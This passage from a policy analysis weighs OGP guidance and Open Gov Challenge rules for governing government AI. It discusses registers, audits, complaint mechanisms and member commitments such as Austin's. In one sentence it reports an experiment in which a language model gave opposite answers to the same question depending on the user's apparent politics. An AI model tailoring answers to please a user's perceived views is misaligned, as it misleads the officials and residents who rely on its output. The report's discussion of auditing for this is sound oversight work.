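They suggest first asking whether to use AI at all. Officials should consider what public benefit the tool adds, whom it could harm and whom it might exclude, and then place it in one of the four risk levels of the EU's AI Act. These questions are a good way to start a discussion, but, as with Canada's assessment, officials who want a tool can play down its risks. The Act assigns many systems to a level according to their use, such as recruitment or law enforcement. A city could likewise treat listed uses as high risk however its staff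 answer the questions.

The paper recommends that governments publish the requirements, evaluation criteria and contract terms for their purchases. It also recommends human review before any system that significantly affects people makes a final decision. Austin has committed through OGP to develop ways for staff and residents to report AI errors, and procedures to investigate and fix them. This is close to a complaint mechanism, which OGP members have rarely tried.

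The paper also presents AI as a promising way to widen participation. Bogotá used its chatbot, Chatico, in consultations on the city's development plan, and 82% of the people who engaged through it had never joined a public consultation before. This is good evidence that the chatbot reached new people, but it doesn't show whether their views changed the plan.

### Generative AI

The Guide's tools work best when an agency adopts a known system for a known task. Generative AI often enters government differently, as the Open Algorithms Network discussed on 22 October 2026. Staff may use a chatbot without permission, which OGP calls "shadow use", or a pilot may quietly become permanent. In either case, the agency may never reach the stage where its rules require an assessment. A commitment could require every pilot to stop on a set date unless the agency publishes an evaluation. Shadow use is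 harder to control, but offering staff an approved tool and letting them report past use without punishment would probably reveal more of it than a ban.

OGP also concluded that human sign-off is not enough. Michele Loi, an independent researcher, described an experiment in which a language model gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether the user seemed left- or right-leaning. An official who only checked the facts could approve either answer. OGP recommends questioning the prompt and its assumptions and comparing perspectives. For a benefits decision, the reviewer should also read the claimant's file before the AI's summary, at least in a sample of cases, to see what the summary leaves out.

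Generative AI's output is easier to review when its task is narrow. Rubén Vela Izquierdo, a Spanish justice ministry official, explained that in Spain's justice sector, experts design legal templates and generative AI fills in the gaps instead of writing whole judgments. A reviewer can check what it filled in against the case file. This approach won't work for open-ended tasks such as research, for which OGP suggests traceable sources. Sometimes a simpler tool than generative AI is enough.

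Governments also depend on suppliers and can't control their decisions, such as when to update a model. Divij Joshi of ODI Global, a think tank, cited France, Singapore and the UK as examples of building shared capacity across ministries. Smaller agencies would benefit most. They can share testing without sharing a contract, which avoids locking them all into the same terms.

According to OGP, audits, impact assessments and transparency rules are still essential but need to account for systems that change and give different answers to the same request. Applied to the Guide's reforms, this suggests the following changes:

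| Tool | What still works | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register | Listing systems and their purposes | Include pilots, general-purpose assistants and new AI features in existing software |
| Impact assessment | Deciding whether to use a system | Assess each type of task, and repeat after major model updates |
| Audit | Looking for errors and bias | Repeat the same request and vary what the model knows about the user |
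| Notice to affected people | Explaining that AI played a part | Cover summaries and drafts that inform a human decision |
| Purchasing guidelines | Setting terms before signing | Require notice of model changes and access for testing |
| Staff training | Explaining a system's limits | Teach staff to question prompts and check original documents |

### The case for democratic control

OGP's political statements offer less help with design. The *Vitoria-Gasteiz Declaration*, which OGP's Steering Committee approved in September 2025, mentions AI in one clause on international cooperation, where signatories promise to align open government with wider global efforts, including the governance of AI. A minister could cite this clause as political support for a register, but the declaration doesn't require one.

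*Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*, a June 2026 Open Government Partnership (OGP) essay by Henri Verdier, France's former ambassador for digital affairs, makes the more ambitious argument that the people affected by AI should help decide its future through open and continuing debate. Verdier argues that a handful of companies, investors and researchers are driving AI, while governments have agreed on principles that barely affect its direction. The essay cites efforts to open up this debate in the Dominican Republic, Colombia and Nigeria. These show that governments will let people take part in drafting national rules, but not yet that doing so changes what AI companies build. Verdier also repeats OGP's two-year deadline and its argument about lock-in, adding a comparison with social media but no new evidence about government systems.

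Verdier criticises global discussions of AI safety for often focusing on unknown existential risks while present harms go unaddressed. The essay's examples of present harm, including Australia's Robodebt scandal and the Dutch fraud detection system, are serious, but they don't show that concern about future risks caused governments to neglect them. Verdier also warns about extreme concentrations of power and the spread of cyber-intrusion tools, which also concern many people who work on AI safety. Independent testing and the authority to halt a system would help with both present harms and future risks. Public debate is a good way to decide whether a city should photograph homeless people's tents, but it takes specialist testing to find out whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

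## Entering the Open Gov Challenge and judging the result

A government can also enter a well-designed commitment in the Open Gov Challenge. Entry offers publicity, technical help, contact with peers and a chance at an award, but it doesn't make the commitment more binding.

### The entry rules

A commitment must pass all four tests in the Open Government Partnership's *About the Open Gov Challenge*:

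- It advances the goals of one of the Challenge's ten areas.
- It includes verifiable reforms that the government has yet to carry out when it submits the commitment.
- It serves at least one open government value: transparency, civic participation or public accountability.
- A public institution leads it. The institution can belong to any branch or level of government in an OGP member, and civil society can help but cannot own the commitment.

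OGP defines public accountability as rules and mechanisms that make officials justify their actions, act on criticism and accept responsibility for failures. An algorithm register on its own doesn't make officials do these things, but it can still qualify because transparency is enough. The tests therefore don't push members towards accountability, the value they have most neglected in digital governance.

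OGP has no separate test for ambition, but it encourages "possible game changers", binding changes across government, and reforms that few other members have tried. It also says it wrote the scope of each area to promote ambition. This leaves a lot to the Support Unit's judgment.

Members used to flag their own entries on the commitment template, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Raising Ambition through the Open Gov Challenge*. Since September 2026, the Support Unit has reviewed every commitment OGP receives. *The Open Gov Challenge* says the unit does this monthly, makes the final decision and notifies the submitters of eligible commitments. Submitters can then opt out of having OGP publicise the commitment as a Challenge entry. A ministry might do this if early publicity would complicate negotiations with parliament.

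The staff who write the guidance make this decision, and it may be the first outside judgment on a new commitment because the IRM has paused its early design reviews. A standalone commitment can enter the Challenge without any later IRM review, and OGP expects but does not require civil society to help write it. When judging a Challenge entry, it helps to check which route it took.

Governments should aim to finish Challenge commitments before March 2028, when OGP's current strategy ends. A commitment in a country's official portfolio must run for at least a year, so it would have to start by the end of February 2027 to meet that target. A reform that needs longer, such as a new law, can still enter because the finish date is not one of the four tests.

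### How the digital governance area has changed

OGP has published three versions of this area's wording. The 2023 version is in the Guide's AI chapter, the 2024 version is in *How to Advance Digital Governance Reform through the Open Gov Challenge*, and the current version is in *Open Government Challenge Areas*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI and data protection | Adds automated decision-making | Adds digital public infrastructure |
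| Disclosure | Underlying data, for example through registers | Same | Data, model cards or registers for government's automated decisions |
| Assessment | Human rights impact assessments | Same | Same, for the use of new technologies |
| Complaints | Public grievance mechanisms | Same | Same, where public-facing services use technology |
| Oversight | Independent agencies | Same | Independent agencies that can scrutinise government's use of technology |
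| Participation | Public consultation | Public participation | Participation in shaping public technology or its governance |
| Inclusion | Digital inclusion or preventing online discrimination | Adds disinformation | Drops disinformation |
| Personal data | No separate item | Transparency, accountability and consent | Same, with data ownership models as an example |
| Exclusions | None | None | Three types of reform |

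Digital public infrastructure means shared systems that many services rely on, such as digital identity and payments. Including it makes sense because if the identity system wrongly rejects someone, that person may lose access to several services at once.

A model card is a short document describing what an AI model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. It suits generative AI, which has no simple decision rule to publish. But the supplier often writes the card, and it covers the model rather than how a particular agency uses it. An agency that publishes a model card should still publish a register entry about its own use.

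The new exclusions cover:

- promoting digital technology without a clear focus on how government will use and govern it, which includes putting services online, building phone apps and adopting AI tools;
- open data reforms, including data portals;
- technical readiness, such as better internet connections.

The first exclusion matters most for AI. Governments can easily present a new AI tool as a reform, and under the earlier wordings they could argue that it belonged in this area. OGP now requires them to say how they will govern the tool.

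OGP rejects one-off consultations in the public participation and climate areas, but it has no such rule for digital governance. A single workshop on AI could therefore qualify for the Challenge, even if the agency ignored what people said.

### Applying the rules to four proposals

If a welfare ministry proposes a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, the Support Unit should reject the proposal, because adopting an AI tool is not enough to qualify. Better service is a legitimate goal, but the proposal gives the public no new information about the system and no new power over it.

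The ministry then promises to publish a register entry for the chatbot and create a way for people to complain about wrong answers. This version would probably qualify because it includes both disclosure and a grievance mechanism, but it would still be a modest reform if it covered only one chatbot. The ministry could make it more ambitious by accepting complaints from anyone affected by any of its automated systems and publishing how it resolved each type of complaint.

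An open data portal does not qualify in the digital governance area, even if it holds data from hundreds of agencies. It may qualify under access to information, where OGP accepts disclosure frameworks that meet two of three conditions: a law requires them, they apply across government, and they require open formats. The ministry would have to propose a duty to disclose, with the portal as the way to fulfill it.

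A finished algorithm register also does not qualify, because the Challenge only accepts commitments with work still to do. OGP could share the register as a success story, but this does not count towards the Challenge's performance. To enter, the government would need new milestones, such as adding local councils' systems or having an independent auditor search for missing entries.

### What members have promised and delivered

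Ghana's Ministry of Information promised to set up a working group with civil society to assess how existing laws on misinformation and disinformation affect human rights. The group would also work on fact-checking, media literacy and public education. OGP chose this commitment as its example of a promising digital governance entry but has not reported any results. The commitment has little to do with government algorithms. Under the September rules, it would fit better in the media freedom area, which now covers disinformation.

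Italy promised national dialogues on bias in the AI systems that its public administration uses. According to the Open Government Partnership, the government will work with civil society to raise awareness of the risks, help monitor discrimination and decide together how the public sector uses AI. The commitment fits the current rules well. However, counting how many of the problems participants raised led an agency to correct or withdraw a system would measure success better than counting meetings, because the government could hold every dialogue without changing any system.

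Austin, Texas, made the most specific promise of the three. The Open Government Partnership's *Explore and establish a process for AI accountability* describes a framework for assessing AI tools before the city buys or uses them, and covers how staff and residents can report errors. The city planned to form a coalition by February 2025, develop and test the framework by October, and start using it by December. The commitment runs until December 2026.

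The inception report on Austin's plan rated the commitment's verifiability as "unclear". The milestones help explain why. "Develop, test, and iterate accountability framework" does not specify what the framework must contain or who must use it. A milestone to publish, by a set date, a list of every AI tool in use would have been much easier to check.

On 23 December 2025 the city's technology department issued a memo that covered much of what the city had promised. The memo set rules for procurement, required human review of all uses of AI, and planned a public AI registry and regular audits, as Hoodline's *Austin Requires Human Oversight For City AI* (2026) reports. The department is also to publish audit findings that aren't confidential, and the city will explain how residents can raise concerns.

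This is good evidence that Austin acted, but weaker evidence that it acted because of OGP. Hoodline connects the memo to a Texas AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and to a council resolution that a city workers' union helped shape. The memo consists largely of plans, so a reviewer would need to see the registry, the audit findings and what happened to residents' reports before calling the commitment a success.

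Austin, which joined OGP in 2016, remained a member after the United States withdrew. In July 2026 the Open Government Partnership's *Austin, United States* still listed the city as implementing three commitments. An Independent Monitoring Body, rather than the IRM, assesses local commitments. American cities that are not OGP members can no longer enter the Challenge, because a non-member city is eligible only if its country belongs to OGP.

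Nigeria received the most recognition. At the October 2025 summit, it won the regional award for Africa and the Middle East and the overall award for digital governance, according to PRNigeria's *Nigeria Wins Two Major Global Awards* (2025). Its technology agency, NITDA, led the work with Dataphyte, a civil society organisation (Digital Times Nigeria, 2025). The regional award recognised a commitment to "advancing Open Digital Governance", which need not involve AI.

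OGP gave these awards for ambition and promises in its *Open Gov Challenge Awards* (2025) that the next round will also consider proven impact. Nigeria's national plan shows why impact matters. In OGP's *Nigeria Results Report 2023-2025* (2026), the IRM found that most of the plan's 13 commitments had limited completion, partly because the government changed after the 2023 elections. Almost all had moderate results.

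### The IRM's ratings and the record so far

The IRM rates commitments in three ways. It rates ambition, which it calls "potential for results", as unclear, modest or substantial by comparing the commitment's text with the current situation in that policy area. For completion, it checks how much of the promised work the government did. For early results, it compares how open the government was before and after the action plan.

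OGP's 2023 fact sheet gives the share of commitments that did well on each rating:

| Rating | What counts | Digital governance | All OGP commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Substantial potential for results | 35% | 48% |
| Completion | Substantially or fully implemented within the plan period | 74% | 61% |
| Early results | Significant improvement in openness | 19% | 24% |

Governments mostly did what they promised on digital governance, but few of those promises made government much more open. One likely reason is that they promised things that were easy to finish. Croatia, for example, committed to training officials in data protection, which may be useful but doesn't require telling the public anything new.

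The sample is so small that two or three commitments could account for the five-point gap in early results. The 13-point gap in ambition is more convincing. Strong early results are also uncommon elsewhere. The Open Government Partnership's *Civic Space Fact Sheet* (2023) reports them for 13% of commitments on civic freedoms.

New Zealand had one of the better results. After a 2018 commitment and months of public consultation, its statistics agency released an Algorithm Charter, which 27 government agencies had signed by October 2021. The charter sets standards for the safe and ethical use of algorithms, but it is voluntary, and the agencies that signed it may not have changed their systems.

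The number of digital governance commitments grew from 62 in June 2023 to 163 in November 2026. These totals include subjects such as surveillance and online disinformation, so the number on AI is smaller. OGP does not appear to have published a newer summary of ratings for digital governance, so it is unclear whether the later commitments are any more ambitious. Drafters can filter OGP's list by all three ratings to find commitments with strong early results, which are better models than those that governments merely completed.

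### Does the Challenge raise ambition?

By April 2026, the Open Government Partnership (OGP) had accepted 175 commitments from 42 countries into the Challenge. OGP says in its latest annual report that more than half of the assessed submissions are highly ambitious, "well above the 18% global OGP average".

The 18% is hard to reconcile with OGP's other figures. The 2023 fact sheets put the average at 48%, and the *OGP 2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) put it at 45% of 4,595 commitments. A 2025 version of the *OGP Data Dashboard* gave 40% of 4,615. Adding 20 commitments can't lower an average by five points, so OGP must have changed some ratings or the way it counts them. The 18% may reflect a stricter definition or only recent plans, but the annual report does not explain it. If the right comparison is 40%, the Challenge's lead is much smaller. OGP also does not give the number of submissions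 assessed.

Even a correct average would not show that the Challenge makes governments more ambitious, because OGP designed the Challenge to attract ambitious commitments. If a ministry had already planned a strong law on algorithms, accepting that commitment into the Challenge would improve the Challenge's figures without changing what the ministry did. Automatic review makes this more likely, because a government can now be part of the Challenge without responding to it.

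A better test would be whether ambition, defined the same way throughout, has risen across all OGP commitments since 2023. Researchers could also compare members that received help through the Challenge with similar members that did not. The IRM was due to carry out mid-term and end-term reviews of the Challenge, which would suit both comparisons.

The Challenge has so far had little to do with AI. The most common areas are anti-corruption, public participation and justice among national entries, and public participation, climate and fiscal openness among local ones. An early Open Government Partnership (OGP) list of 46 entries included only one on digital governance, from Ghana, and none on AI. OGP has since highlighted Austin and Italy on its AI page, but its annual report gives no total for AI. A government with a serious AI commitment would therefore have few competitors and could meet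 OGP's description of ambition, which is doing what few other members have done.

### Do voluntary commitments work?

Two critics with opposite politics have argued that OGP is ineffective. The U.S. General Services Administration said so when it withdrew from OGP, and also objected to outside judgment of an elected government. Three months earlier, the American open government advocate Alexander Howard (2025) had complained in *Why hasn’t OGP put US government under review?* that OGP judged the United States too little.

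Howard wrote that a coalition of watchdog groups had asked OGP to place the United States under immediate review, and that OGP had repeatedly declined. OGP opened a case, wrote to the deputy secretary of state and hired consultants, but the letter went unanswered and the United States kept its seat on the Steering Committee. Howard also doubted that IRM reports can change behaviour when they appear online months later with no official publicity, and thought the model had failed in the United States for a decade.

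OGP argues that public review, civil society partners and the example of other countries help reformers get results, and it has some good examples. Ukraine's Challenge commitment on reconstruction spending became DREAM, a system for tracking public investment that is now part of national law. In Nigeria, OGP credits better procurement data with saving the federal government about $155 million in the first half of 2025, and a public register of company owners with helping to recover over $105 million in assets in 2024. The Nigerian procurement agency reported the savings itself, so the savings figure deserves some caution. Even so, these cases are evidence against the American claim that OGP members have made no meaningful improvements.

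They are weaker evidence about AI. Journalists and losing bidders have reasons to search contract data and know what to look for. Fewer people can spot a problem in a register entry about a benefits algorithm, so publishing it may put less pressure on the agency. OGP also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 90% of civil society respondents said their country's OGP initiatives reflected their priorities to some or a large extent. But people who take part in OGP are more likely to value it, and a government may not carry out the priorities in its plan.

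Howard is right that OGP can do little about a government that has stopped cooperating. Suspending such a member, as OGP did with Georgia, doesn't restore the abandoned reforms. Voluntary commitments are more useful to an official who already wants a reform, because they provide a deadline, allies outside government and a public record that makes the reform more embarrassing to drop. It is unclear how often these reforms outlast the official. OGP is funding research in Uruguay on which past commitments became lasting policies, and similar studies elsewhere would provide better evidence than awards or completion rates.

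A drafter can also make a commitment harder to abandon by having it create a lasting rule. In the September 2026 text, OGP defines "institutionalization" as creating or strengthening binding administrative, executive or legal instruments that survive a change of government. It uses the term in the fiscal openness and justice areas but not in digital governance, so an AI commitment can qualify without creating a lasting rule. The drafter should still include one. For example, a ministry could promise that by a set date it will issue an order barring its agencies from using a new system until they have registered it. Residents and oversight bodies could then hold the agencies to the order after the OGP commitment has ended.
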